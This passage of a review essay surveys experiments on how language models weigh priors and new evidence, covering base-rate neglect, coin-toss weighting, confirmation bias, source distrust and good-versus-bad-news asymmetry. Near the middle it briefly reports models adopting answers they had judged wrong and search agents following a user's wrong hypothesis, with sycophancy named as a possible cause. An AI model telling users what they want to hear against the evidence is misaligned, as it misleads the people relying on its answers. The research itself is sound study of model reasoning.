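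Seven models discounted less than the law predicted, and the two largest Llama models discounted more. A word-for-word repeat had much less effect than a new message, which is sensible because a repeat adds no information, but the law has no term for repetition. Kawada and Kellis didn't test series longer than two messages, so the formula for n messages is an extrapolation.

### Neglect or sensible doubt

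If a problem states that urn A was chosen with probability 0.8, giving that number a weight of 0.4 is a mistake. There is less reason to rely on a model's first guess at an arithmetic problem, and many first guesses in this experiment were poor. On 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model, the most common wrong answer had more prior support than the correct one. The median ratio between the two was about 18 in one model and about 15,000 in another.

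A reasoner that knows its guesses are overconfident should make them less extreme. Suppose that when a model gives odds of 99 to 1, it is right only nine times in ten, so the odds should be 9 to 1. Multiplying its log-odds by 0.48 corrects this. The correction looks exactly like base-rate neglect when it is measured against the model's raw first guess.

But a model that doubted its first guess for this reason should doubt it by the same amount whoever sends the message. A more reliable source should get a larger evidence tilt, but it doesn't change the quality of the first guess. The much lower prior weights for tools are hard to explain this way, unless the model takes the presence of a calculator as a sign that the problem is harder than it looks. A sensible correction should also happen only once, but these models discounted their belief again when a second message arrived. So some of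 the discount may well be reasonable, but probably not all of it.

The size of the discount is also uncertain. Kawada and Kellis report that their measure of prior support is noisy, and noise in a measured prior can create the appearance of neglect. Their accuracy results don't settle the question either. On problems that a model would otherwise have answered correctly 76% of the time, a wrong answer close to the truth cut its accuracy to 22%. But a Bayesian that trusted the source would have been misled too. (The models also adopted many answers that they had judged wrong when asked to check them, which bears more on honest reasoning than on beta.)

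### How many observations a belief is worth

The weight a prior deserves is easier to determine when the prior rests on a known amount of evidence. If a model has seen 64 tosses of a coin, its belief about the coin should count as much as 64 new tosses. Li and colleagues built their experiments on this idea.

Their prompts describe a coin with an unknown but fixed probability of heads. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over that probability and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a (k+1)/(n+2) chance of heads. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%, but the next toss should move the first estimate much further than the second. A model's current estimate therefore doesn't show how much the next toss would change it.

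To measure this, Li and colleagues gave a model old evidence with various proportions of heads, added m new tosses that were 25% or 75% heads, and fitted a regression:

new estimate = c + a × old proportion + S × new proportion

The slope a (unrelated to the a in the evidence-integration law) is the influence of the old evidence, and S is the influence of the new tosses. The old belief is then worth this many observations:

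w = m × a/S

For a Bayesian with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.195. Then w is 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, which matches the number of old tosses.

Using a ratio keeps w unchanged when a model shrinks all its probabilities toward 50% by the same proportion. If it reports every probability at half its proper distance from 50%, for example, both slopes are halved and w is still 64. A Grether regression on the same answers would find a low alpha and a low beta. However, a low w can come from too little weight on the old evidence or too much on the new, and telling which requires looking at the two slopes.

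The old evidence came in two main forms: a record that listed every toss in order and a summary that gave only the numbers of heads and tails. Both should be worth the same. Li and colleagues also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability that the next toss is heads. These have the same Bayesian answer. For five of the nine open models, 64 observations were worth:

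| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

All nine models gave a record of 64 tosses too little weight, equivalent to 20 to 53 observations. The weight of a summary ranged from 9 to 151 observations. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When asked about the next toss, the three largest models gave too little weight to the old evidence (a slope of 0.50 to 0.65 instead of 0.78) and too much to the new tosses (a slope of 0.32 to 0.38 instead of about 0.20).

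A model can therefore neglect its prior when the evidence is a list and give it too much weight when the same evidence is a pair of numbers. Some of the high figures are averages over very different answers. Asked about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the proportion from the summary unchanged in 74% of its answers and used the new tosses in many of the others. An average that equates the summary with 100 observations therefore doesn't mean that any single answer gave it that weight.

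Layout also changed which error the models appeared to make. When Li and colleagues put 16 new tosses on a separate line after a record of 64, the next-token probabilities of three models followed the new tosses with slopes of 0.36 to 0.76, well above the Bayesian 0.20, so the models appeared to neglect the earlier record. When the same tosses came at the end of the record's own line, the slopes were between 0.00 and 0.18, and the models appeared stubborn instead.

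Li and colleagues suggest that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it and recompute its weight from whatever text they reread. In one test, they prevented Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record. The record's influence on the model's current prediction fell to 34% of its original level, and the record's weight fell to 29%. This fits the rereading explanation but doesn't rule out that the model also stores the weight separately.

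Writing the counts down removed most of the problem. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering the next-toss question, they usually wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. When they reasoned, they gave a record of 64 tosses and a summary of 64 tosses each the weight of 58 to 67 observations.

Some newer proprietary models also did well. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave records and summaries alike a weight of 58 to 64 observations. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave both a weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave records a weight of 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49.

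Neglect is harder to judge when the base rate is stated, because giving it a low weight can be correct. Li and colleagues also had a source, described as accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, report the coin's probability of heads. The three proprietary models treated this report as worth only 0.7 to 2.1 observations. That looks like severe neglect, but the right weight depends on the tosses. Suppose a 95%-accurate source reports a 75% chance of heads, and then only 4 of 16 tosses are heads. If nothing is known about the coin when the source is wrong, the probability that the source was right falls to about 1%, and a Bayesian drops the report almost entirely.

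A weight that changes with the question is harder to justify. Qwen3-8B weighted a reported rate as heavily as 288 observations when the question was about the next 100 tosses, but only as heavily as 10 when it was about the next toss.

### Wrong priors or wrong updates

Gupta and colleagues had taken a more favorable view of how models update. They showed models flips from biased coins and found that predictions moved toward the true rate as the sequences got longer. They concluded that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of the remaining error comes from bad priors, such as the tendency to favor heads.

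Their own results leave room for doubt. To follow predictions flip by flip, they used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that multiplies its old counts by a decay factor before adding each new flip. A factor of 1 would be ordinary Bayesian updating, but the best-fitting factors for eight language models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. A factor of 0.91 limits the combined weight of all the flips so far to about 11 observations, and a factor of 0.31 limits it to about 1.5. This decay is the same kind of compounding discount that Kawada and Kellis later described, applied at every flip.

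The discount wasn't clearly a mistake in that experiment, because the coin did change, and a reasoner that suspects a change should give recent flips more weight. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, the prompt states that the coin's probability is fixed, so old flips are as informative as new ones. The models still gave records too little weight.

Neglect can make a model with a bad prior appear to update correctly. If the model initially favors heads but drops that prior after a few flips, its predictions soon match the observed frequency. Gupta and colleagues scored models by how far their predictions were from the correct ones, and that score improves whether a model weights its prior correctly or discards it. Their finding that models disregard a stated bias also needs qualifying because it is based on next-token probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, a stated rate hardly affects those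 probabilities but almost fully determines the number the model gives when asked.

The later work is consistent with the finding that these models start from bad priors, but it shows that better priors wouldn't be enough. Li and colleagues selected cases in which a model's estimates after a record of 64 tosses and after a summary of 64 were within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record.

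## Giving more weight to evidence that agrees with the prior

Researchers use the term "confirmation bias" for prior-consistent weighting (a kappa below 0, so that contrary evidence counts for less than agreeing evidence), but also for sticking to a stated answer and for looking only for agreeing evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it for "belief entrenchment". Most experiments that report confirmation bias in language models measure something other than kappa.

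### Telling kappa apart from beta and alpha

Suppose a reasoner gives claim A a prior of 0.8 and then receives an 80%-accurate signal. If the signal contradicts A, this is the red-ball problem again, in which several biases give the same wrong answer. A signal that supports A tells them apart:

| Reasoner | Signal supports A | Signal contradicts A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Prior-consistent weighting (kappa of −0.3) | 0.94 | 0.60 |
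| Prior overweighting (beta of 1.3) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Under-reaction (alpha of 0.7) | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The answers to the supporting signal are close together, though, and a readout that compresses high probabilities could hide the differences.

A message with no information is a useful control because a beta of 1.3 still raises the reasoner's probability from 0.80 to 0.86, while kappa has no effect.

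A strong prior is not a bias. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) describes a "tenacious Bayesian" who gives one of five possibilities 90% and each of the others 2.5%. The favorite starts 36 times as likely as any rival, so a rival overtakes it only after three signals that each favor the rival 4 to 1. The reasoner would look stubborn to anyone watching only the favorite, but its alpha and beta are both 1.

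One-sided search is a separate error. A reasoner can correctly weigh everything it reads and still go wrong because it reads mostly evidence that agrees with its prior. Its kappa is 0, and no regression on the evidence it has read will detect the problem.

### Misreading contrary signals

Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) has the best-known economic model of the bias. In the model, a person starts undecided between two claims and gets a series of signals of known accuracy. Once they lean toward one claim, they have probability q of misreading each contrary signal as an agreeing one. They don't know they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule to the signals they think they saw.

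A contrary signal therefore moves them the right way with probability 1 − q and equally far the wrong way with probability q. Its average weight is 1 − 2q, so kappa is −2q. If q is 0.3, contrary signals have 0.4 of their proper weight on average. But each signal has either its full effect or the opposite effect, so no single answer shows a weight of 0.4. A researcher can tell misreading from steady discounting by looking at the spread of answers as well as the average.

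Misreading also lets early mistakes persist. Suppose the signals are 70% accurate and the first one is wrong. The next signal supports the false claim 30% of the time, and the person misreads some of the other 70% as supporting it too. With q at 0.3, they see support for the false claim 51% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30), so the next signal is slightly more likely to strengthen the mistaken belief than to weaken it.

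*Confirmation Bias with Motivated Beliefs* (Charness and Dave, 2017) reports laboratory evidence of the bias. The subjects had a stake in which state of the world was true, which complicates the analysis. If people always believe the claim they want to be true, every contrary signal is also bad news. D and B in the extended equation are then identical, and the regression can recover only the sum of kappa and gamma. To estimate them separately, an experiment needs cases in which people expect the outcome they don't want.

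### Advice for and against a model's own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing kappa directly in language models. It mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, by asking which of two latitudes was right for a given city.

In a second turn, they told Gemma that another language model had answered the same question. This other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set its accuracy and answers. The prompt gave its accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and its answer, which agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or appeared only as "xx". The prompt also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". This made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

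The researchers can hide a language model's first answer from it, which they couldn't do with a person, who would remember it. The model then has only the prompt to go on, while the researchers still know what probability it first gave each option. They took these probabilities from the answer tokens and rescaled them so that the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

They compared Gemma with an ideal observer that takes Gemma's first confidence as the prior and the adviser's stated accuracy as the likelihood. If Gemma is 80% sure and a 70%-accurate adviser disagrees, the odds that Gemma is right fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, so the ideal observer is 63% sure of Gemma's answer. If the adviser agrees, the ideal observer is 90% sure.

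Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The next table gives Gemma's final confidence in its first answer minus the ideal observer's, averaged over trials, so positive numbers mean that Gemma was too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
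|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Contradicts | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When Gemma received no advice, it had no new evidence to weigh, yet seeing its own answer made it much too confident. Kappa can't explain this, but a beta above 1 could, and so could a constant lean toward whatever answer the model sees that it gave. Kumaran and colleagues call this lean a choice-supportive bias.

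Gemma gave contrary advice too much weight when its first answer was hidden. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after contrary advice and 1.10 times as far after agreeing advice, which is the reverse of prior-consistent weighting. When the answer was visible, the figure for contrary advice was still 2.0 after subtracting the average boost from seeing the answer.

In the trials with a visible answer, Gemma remained more confident in its answer after contrary advice than Bayes' rule allows, because its over-reaction to the advice only partly offset a strong commitment to the answer. Someone who had run only these trials would have wrongly inferred a kappa below 0, which produces the same pattern.

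Further experiments showed that Gemma wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and planted a wrong first answer, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. The commitment also disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another language model. Gemma then changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%).

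GPT-4o showed both the commitment and the overreaction to contrary advice. OpenAI's o1-preview showed the commitment, but its token probabilities weren't available, so the researchers couldn't compare it with the ideal observer.

### How large the asymmetry is in log-odds

2.58 and 1.10 are ratios of changes in probability, so they aren't estimates of alpha plus kappa and of alpha. The difference matters because a model that is already confident can raise its probability only a little but can lower it a lot.

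A reasoner with an alpha of 2 and a kappa of 0 over-reacts equally to all evidence. If it is 90% sure of its answer and an 80%-accurate adviser disagrees, its probability falls to 0.36, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.69. That fall is 2.60 times as large as the one under Bayes' rule. If the adviser agrees, its probability rises to 0.993, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.973, and the rise is only 1.28 times as large. A reasoner that gives agreeing and disagreeing evidence the same weight can therefore come close to the pattern that Gemma showed.

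In the same example, a ratio of 1.10 for agreeing advice would correspond to a weight of about 1.2, and a ratio of 2.58 for contrary advice to a weight of about 2.0. Kappa would still be positive, but much smaller than the published ratios suggest. The exact figures depend on the mix of confidence levels and advisers, so a regression in log-odds would estimate its size better.

Contrary advice also had an effect that no weight on the evidence can capture. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question provides no information, so under Bayes' rule its advice should be ignored. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, it usually switched after this adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. That threshold was 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%. A Bayesian's thresholds would be 0.60 and 0.70, because it should switch only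 when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is.

The 50% adviser's log-likelihood ratio is 0, and it stays 0 when multiplied by any alpha or kappa. Merely naming the other option seems to have made Gemma favor it. This resembles the boost that Kawada and Kellis found for any proposed answer. If an agreeing adviser gives the same kind of boost, much of it would not show in answers already near 100%.

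The experiment shows no sign that these models give more weight to evidence that agrees with their prior. There is good evidence that they give more weight to evidence that disagrees with it, but weaker evidence that contrary advice influences them more than twice as much as agreeing advice.

### Visible answers in newer models

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, ran a related experiment on a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, using four-option exam questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. A one-sentence note from "another participant" naming a wrong option made the model lose 27.6% of its correct answers. When the prompt showed the model its own earlier reasoning and answer before the note, the loss fell to 1.9%.

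The same replay also made the model less likely to correct its mistakes. When a note named the right option, the model corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers without the replay and 23.3% with it. Some of that gap is unrelated to the note, because even without advice the model corrected itself less often when it could see its earlier reasoning (8.5% of the time instead of 21.4%). Allowing for this, the replay still reduced the note's effect by 40 percentage points.

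Ni's results differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues on whether the answer has to be the model's own. Replaying the text as another participant's solution reduced the effect of the wrong note by 22.2 points, almost the same as the 22.3 points when the text appeared as the model's own turn. The most likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Ni replayed a worked argument, which is a reason to keep an answer whoever wrote it, while Gemma was given only a letter. Ni also tried quoting only another participant's conclusion, which is closer to what Gemma was given, but too many of those outputs exceeded the length limit for a clear result.

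Other 2026 work also fits the idea that models change an earlier answer more readily when they can't see it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding an agent's own earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested whether its models clung to their priors and found that they overwrote most of the prior at the first batch of data.

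None of this replicates the finding about kappa. Ni's notes came from participants of unknown accuracy, so there was no correct size for the update and no way to compare the weights given to agreeing and contrary advice.

### Studies that report confirmation bias

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) report in *DERELAB* that nearly all of the nine models they tested show confirmation bias. Each test conversation gives the model general rules about things with made-up names, then adds facts one at a time. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether a conclusion follows. They measure the bias in cases where the model has just said yes, as its accuracy on facts that support the conclusion minus its accuracy on facts that defeat it.

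On problems about default rules (rules that hold unless there is an exception), GPT-5.1 had a gap of 94 percentage points. After a defeating fact, it answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. The gap was 67 points for GPT-5-mini and 9 for Gemma-4-31B.

These gaps don't isolate kappa, because a supporting fact leaves the right answer at yes and a defeating fact changes it to no. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, for a gap of 100 points. A model that under-reacts equally to supporting and opposing evidence can have the same gap. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.8, has an alpha of 0.5, and sees 90%-accurate evidence against the claim. It should drop to 0.31 and answer no, but it drops only to 0.57 and still answers yes.

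Sadhu and colleagues found some evidence that the problem lies somewhere other than in how models read the new fact. They also asked models whether each fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" for 95.4% of the defeating facts but revised its conclusion for only 20.3% of them. This looks more like copying, or failing to act on its own answer, than like discounting. However, the labels may not show much prior understanding, since Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on defeating facts fell from 97% to 26% when the researchers asked about the effect before the conclusion.

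*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) examined how models reason in writing before they answer. It tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and treated the probabilities each model gave without reasoning as its prior. The main example was Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model was more confident, it wrote shorter explanations, used a smaller share of them to rule out alternatives, and more often kept its initial answer.

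A confident Bayesian would also change its mind less often, so the last of these findings is not by itself a sign of bias. The model also had no outside evidence to weigh, only an explanation it had written itself, and nobody knows what likelihood ratio such a text should have.

In the study, the more confidently wrong Mistral-7B was at first, the less accurate its final answers were, but it still followed the conclusions of its own explanations about as well. The bias therefore seems to lie mostly in which reasons the model comes up with, which is closer to a one-sided search of its own knowledge than to a kappa below 0.

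Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, directly measured how models search for evidence. They adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. At each turn, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple, and learns whether the triple fits the real rule. The researchers calculated the ratio of triples that broke the model's own guess to triples that fitted it.

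Most of the eleven models mainly proposed triples that fitted their guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 66 triples that did not fit its guess for every 100 that did, and it found the rule in 73% of games. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on proposed 15 for every 100 and found the rule in 21% of games. Instructions borrowed from research on people, such as trying the opposite of the last triple, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

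A model with a kappa of 0 could still do badly at this game if it judges results correctly but chooses tests that can't distinguish its guess from the real rule. For example, if it guesses "increasing even numbers" and the real rule is "increasing numbers", then 8, 10, 12 gets a yes under both rules. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the model shouldn't change its beliefs.

Testing triples that fit the guess isn't always a poor strategy. If the real rule were "consecutive even numbers", 2, 10, 40 would fit the guess but get a no, which would refute it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but note that their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes such tests less useful. Reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 23% to 34% even though it made the search less balanced, with the ratio of triples that break the guess to triples that fit it falling from 0.72 to 0.19.

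Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, come closest to separating how models search for evidence from how they weigh it. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events and had models answer questions using a search tool. In some trials, the user added a wrong hypothesis: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The researchers recorded whether documents supporting the right answer appeared in the search results, whether the model opened one, and its final answer.

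The wrong hypothesis hurt different models at different stages:

| Model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Fewer trials with counter-evidence in results (points) | Fewer trials with counter-evidence opened (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

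The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, and Qwen3-Next found it but often didn't open it. These search failures may be partly mechanical, because a query that repeats the user's suggested name will bring up documents containing that name. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

MiniMax and GLM-5 are the interesting cases for kappa because they usually opened the counter-evidence and still lost accuracy. MiniMax's answers appeared to follow the user's hypothesis in 45% of the trials in which it had opened a document against that hypothesis. Instructing MiniMax to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis increased how often it opened such documents by 7.0 points but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points.

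This could be prior-consistent weighting, but the hypothesis came from the user rather than the model's own prior. Xiao and Yu say trust in the user or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) could also explain the effect. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own hypothesis before searching.

### Distrust of surprising sources

Discounting contrary evidence is sometimes reasonable. A reasoner that is unsure how reliable a source is should trust it less when its claims are surprising. For example, if a model is nearly certain of a claim and a website contradicts it, the website may well be wrong.

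*Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) works out how a Bayesian who doubts a source's stated accuracy would update. The reasoner knows what accuracy the source claims but assigns some probability to the claim being false, in which case the signals come from some other process. In one example, a student is confident in her research and doubts that her adviser's feedback is as accurate as the adviser says. Harsh feedback makes her trust the adviser less, so she discounts it.

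For example, suppose a source claims to be 90% accurate, and the reasoner thinks it equally likely that this is true and that the source is flipping a coin. The reasoner gives claim A a prior of 0.9. If the source supports A, the reasoner's trust in the source rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and its belief in A rises to 0.95. If the source contradicts A, trust falls to 0.26 and belief falls to 0.79. If the reasoner had fully trusted the source, its belief in A would have risen to 0.99 in the first case and fallen to 0.50 in the second.

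Measured in log-odds, the doubter gives the agreeing and contrary signals equal weight. It treats the source as an even mixture of a 90%-accurate source and a coin flip, which is 70% accurate whichever claim it supports, so its alpha is 0.39 and its kappa is 0. Measured in probability, the same updates look like a clear case of prior-consistent weighting, because the doubter moved 62% as far as a fully trusting Bayesian after the agreeing signal and only 26% as far after the contrary one.

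More generally, a Bayesian's likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so distrust of a source lowers alpha but doesn't change kappa, as long as the doubts are unrelated to which claim is true and apply equally to both signals. The objection is therefore serious for studies that measure changes in probability or count changed answers, but weaker for a regression in log-odds that includes both agreeing and contrary evidence.

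If a reasoner suspects that a source would report B whatever the truth, it should give a report of B less weight than a report of A. If the reasoner also starts out favoring A, this looks like a negative kappa, meaning extra weight on evidence that agrees with the prior. An experimenter can distinguish the two by also testing the reasoner with a prior that favors B. If the cause is suspicion of the source, reports of B should still count for less.

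The case is harder when a reasoner's suspicions about a source depend on what it already believes. Noor and Yang show that in their model, one signal in each direction can strengthen the beliefs of people on opposite sides only if their suspicions about the source differ along with their priors. A language model could easily have suspicions that depend on its beliefs in a similar way. It may have become confident in a claim and learned that people who deny it are usually unreliable from the same training text. Its kappa would then be negative for a defensible reason.

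Doubt about the adviser's stated accuracy can't explain Gemma's over-reaction, since it would be a reason to move less. But the prompt also described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, so the two models might make the same mistakes, which might justify some of the asymmetry. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time when Gemma is right and 40% of the time when Gemma is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33 for agreement and 2 for disagreement. For an independent adviser with the same overall accuracy of about 70%, it would be 2.33 for both. In this example, disagreement should count for more than agreement, but for less than it does for the ideal observer.

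The usual remedy is to state the source's reliability in the prompt, as Kumaran and colleagues did, but this works only if the model believes the statement. An experimenter can instead establish reliability by having the source answer a series of other questions that the model can check. It also helps if the experimenter asks the model to estimate the source's accuracy just before the test message and calculates the log-likelihood ratio from that estimate. If the source's errors are independent of the model's and each claim is the favorite equally often, a kappa that stays below 0 is hard to attribute to distrust.

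## Giving different weight to good and bad news

Updating is asymmetric when gamma is not 0, and gamma is below 0 if bad news counts for less. Asymmetric updating is possible only if the reasoner prefers one outcome. For example, a red ball is good or bad news only if the reasoner stands to win something when the ball comes from urn B.

An experimenter can tell gamma from kappa only if the prior sometimes disfavors the preferred outcome, because otherwise bad news always contradicts the prior. Suppose the urn that pays a prize has a prior of 0.2, and a signal that is 80% accurate points to it. This good news contradicts the prior. A reasoner whose only bias is a gamma of −0.3 still gives the correct answer, 0.50, but one whose only bias is a kappa of −0.3 gives 0.40.

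A constant lean toward the preferred outcome can also look like asymmetric updating. Starting from a prior of 0.50, a reasoner with an alpha of 1 and a gamma of −0.3 gives the paying urn a probability of 0.80 after an 80%-accurate signal for it and 0.27 after one against it. A reasoner with an alpha of 0.85, a gamma of 0 and a lean of 0.21 gives the same two answers. An uninformative signal can distinguish the two reasoners, because the first stays at 0.50 and the second moves to 0.55.

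### Good news about oneself

Economists looked for this bias by giving people noisy feedback about themselves. Eil and Rao (2011) had participants estimate how they ranked against each other in intelligence and looks, and found that participants gave more weight to good news. However, Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, notes that the effect appeared for looks but not for intelligence.

Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), asked people how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test. People gave positive feedback substantially more weight than negative feedback and updated too little overall. Some later did the same task on behalf of a robot, and both biases were much weaker. This suggests that people discounted bad news because it was about them.

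Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used a wider set of comparisons and reached a different conclusion. In the experiment, 326 subjects judged the chances of four events. Two depended on rolls of virtual dice, one on historical temperatures, and one on the subject's performance in a math and verbal quiz. Some subjects stood to win $80 if a particular event had happened. After stating a prior, each subject received three signals, each with a two-thirds chance of being true.

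Subjects in Coutts's study gave more weight to signals that an event had not happened, the opposite of what Möbius and colleagues found. They did so to a similar degree whether the event concerned their own performance, an $80 prize or a dice roll in which they had no stake. The dice result makes self-regard a poor explanation for the asymmetry, although the asymmetry looked stronger for oneself when Coutts compared only judgments about one's own quiz performance with judgments about another person's.

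To estimate gamma, an experimenter therefore has to measure the gap between the weights on good and bad news, then subtract the same gap measured when nothing is at stake. This matters for language models because the hoped-for outcome is often the "yes" answer. The forecasters that Lu and Zhang tested moved toward "yes" after almost any news coverage, and if somebody had also wanted "yes" to be the answer, this shift would have looked like optimism.

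### A prize that moves with nothing else

Barron's experiment comes close to the ideal design. Its 222 participants, in London and Berlin, saw balls drawn from one of two urns, and each ball indicated the correct urn with 62.5% accuracy. Barron told them the prior probability of urn A, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6 across rounds. Participants in two of the three groups received a £10 bonus if the urn was A and 10 pence if it was B, so the urn they preferred was likely in some rounds and unlikely in others. The third group, the control, saw identical evidence but received 10 pence either way.

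These are the estimated weights, after a correction described below:

| Group | Signals for A | Signals for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 1.09 | 1.16 | +0.07 |
| £10 on A, payoffs shown combined | 1.02 | 1.12 | +0.10 |
| £10 on A, payoffs shown separately | 1.14 | 1.11 | −0.03 |

The last column would be gamma if the bonus made A the preferred urn. But none of the differences is statistically significant, and the group with no stake had a difference of about the same size. Barron also compared answers directly, without a regression. People who had the same prior and had seen one equally informative ball gave similar answers whether or not they had money on urn A, which also counts against a constant lean toward the paying urn.

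The correction deals with hedging. Participants earned extra money for accurate probabilities, so someone whose £10 depended on the urn being A could insure against losing it by reporting a low probability for A. Participants hedged more when the payoff table made the opportunity obvious. Barron measured the distortion by asking them, under the same payoffs, for probabilities they already knew, such as the chance that a random number from 1 to 100 is at most 75. The same check would be useful for a language model, since a promised bonus might change the probability it reports for reasons unrelated to how it weighs evidence.

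Barron used urns partly because feedback about personal traits can make people seem to weigh good and bad news differently when they don't. Suppose half of a group ranks high and updates perfectly, while the other half ranks low and never updates. If feedback is right two-thirds of the time, two-thirds of the good news goes to the high-ranked half. The average weight is then 0.67 on good news and 0.33 on bad news, although each person weighs both equally. A researcher who pooled several language models and gave each one feedback on its own accuracy could find the same false difference, because stronger models would get more good news and might also update better.

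The evidence from humans is mixed. Barron counts three economics papers in which people give more weight to good news, three in which they give more to bad news, and five, including Barron's own, with no asymmetry. Stakes, priors and subject matter don't explain why the results differ. Most psychologists who study the question report that people give more weight to good news, but others have criticized their methods. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a strong asymmetry in an experiment with its own control condition and attributed it to the pleasure or pain of holding a belief. So there is no settled human result that we should expect language models to reproduce.

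### What a language model could prefer

A person in Barron's experiment presumably wants £10. It is less clear what would make one outcome better than another for a language model. There are at least four candidates, and an experimenter can switch each of them on and off:

| Source of the preference | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The prompt promises the model points if the urn is A | The model gets the same points for either urn |
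| The model's own choice | The model picks an urn and wins if it picked correctly | Somebody else picks the urn and wins or loses |
| A persona's interest | The model plays an employee of a company that profits if A is true | The model plays an analyst with no stake |
| The user's wish | The user hopes that A is true | The user doesn't mind either way |

In each case, the experimenter should also run the test with urn B as the preferred one, to avoid mistaking a general bias toward A for a preference.

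A promise of points may not give a model a preference for either answer. The experimenter can check by letting it choose whether to bet on the likely urn or the unlikely one, with points for a correct bet. If it doesn't reliably choose the likely urn, the points haven't created a preference. Training rewards are harder to use. An experimenter could reward one copy of the model for answering "A" during training, but this would probably teach it to favor saying "A", which is different from reading the evidence selectively.

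If the model's own choice creates the preference, a model that learns the prior before picking an urn will usually pick the likely one, and bad news will then contradict the prior again. The experimenter can avoid this by revealing the prior only after the model picks, so that half of its picks turn out to be the less likely urn.

An experiment that gives a model a persona may measure the persona's beliefs rather than the model's. A model playing a salesperson may write what a salesperson would say, even if it would give an unbiased estimate when asked to drop the role. Asking for estimates both in and out of the role would show whether the bias remains when the model drops it.

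The user's stated wish must give no evidence about the right answer. If the user says "I think it's A" and might know something, a reasoner should move toward A. "I bet on A after tossing a coin" shows which answer would please the user but gives no evidence about the urn.

### Learning rates for good and bad surprises

The best-known result on language models concerns the second candidate, the model's own choices. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, a model now several generations old, play slot machines. At each turn, the prompt listed the past plays and their payouts, and the model chose which of two machines to play next. The researchers did 50 runs, each with 96 turns spread over four casinos.

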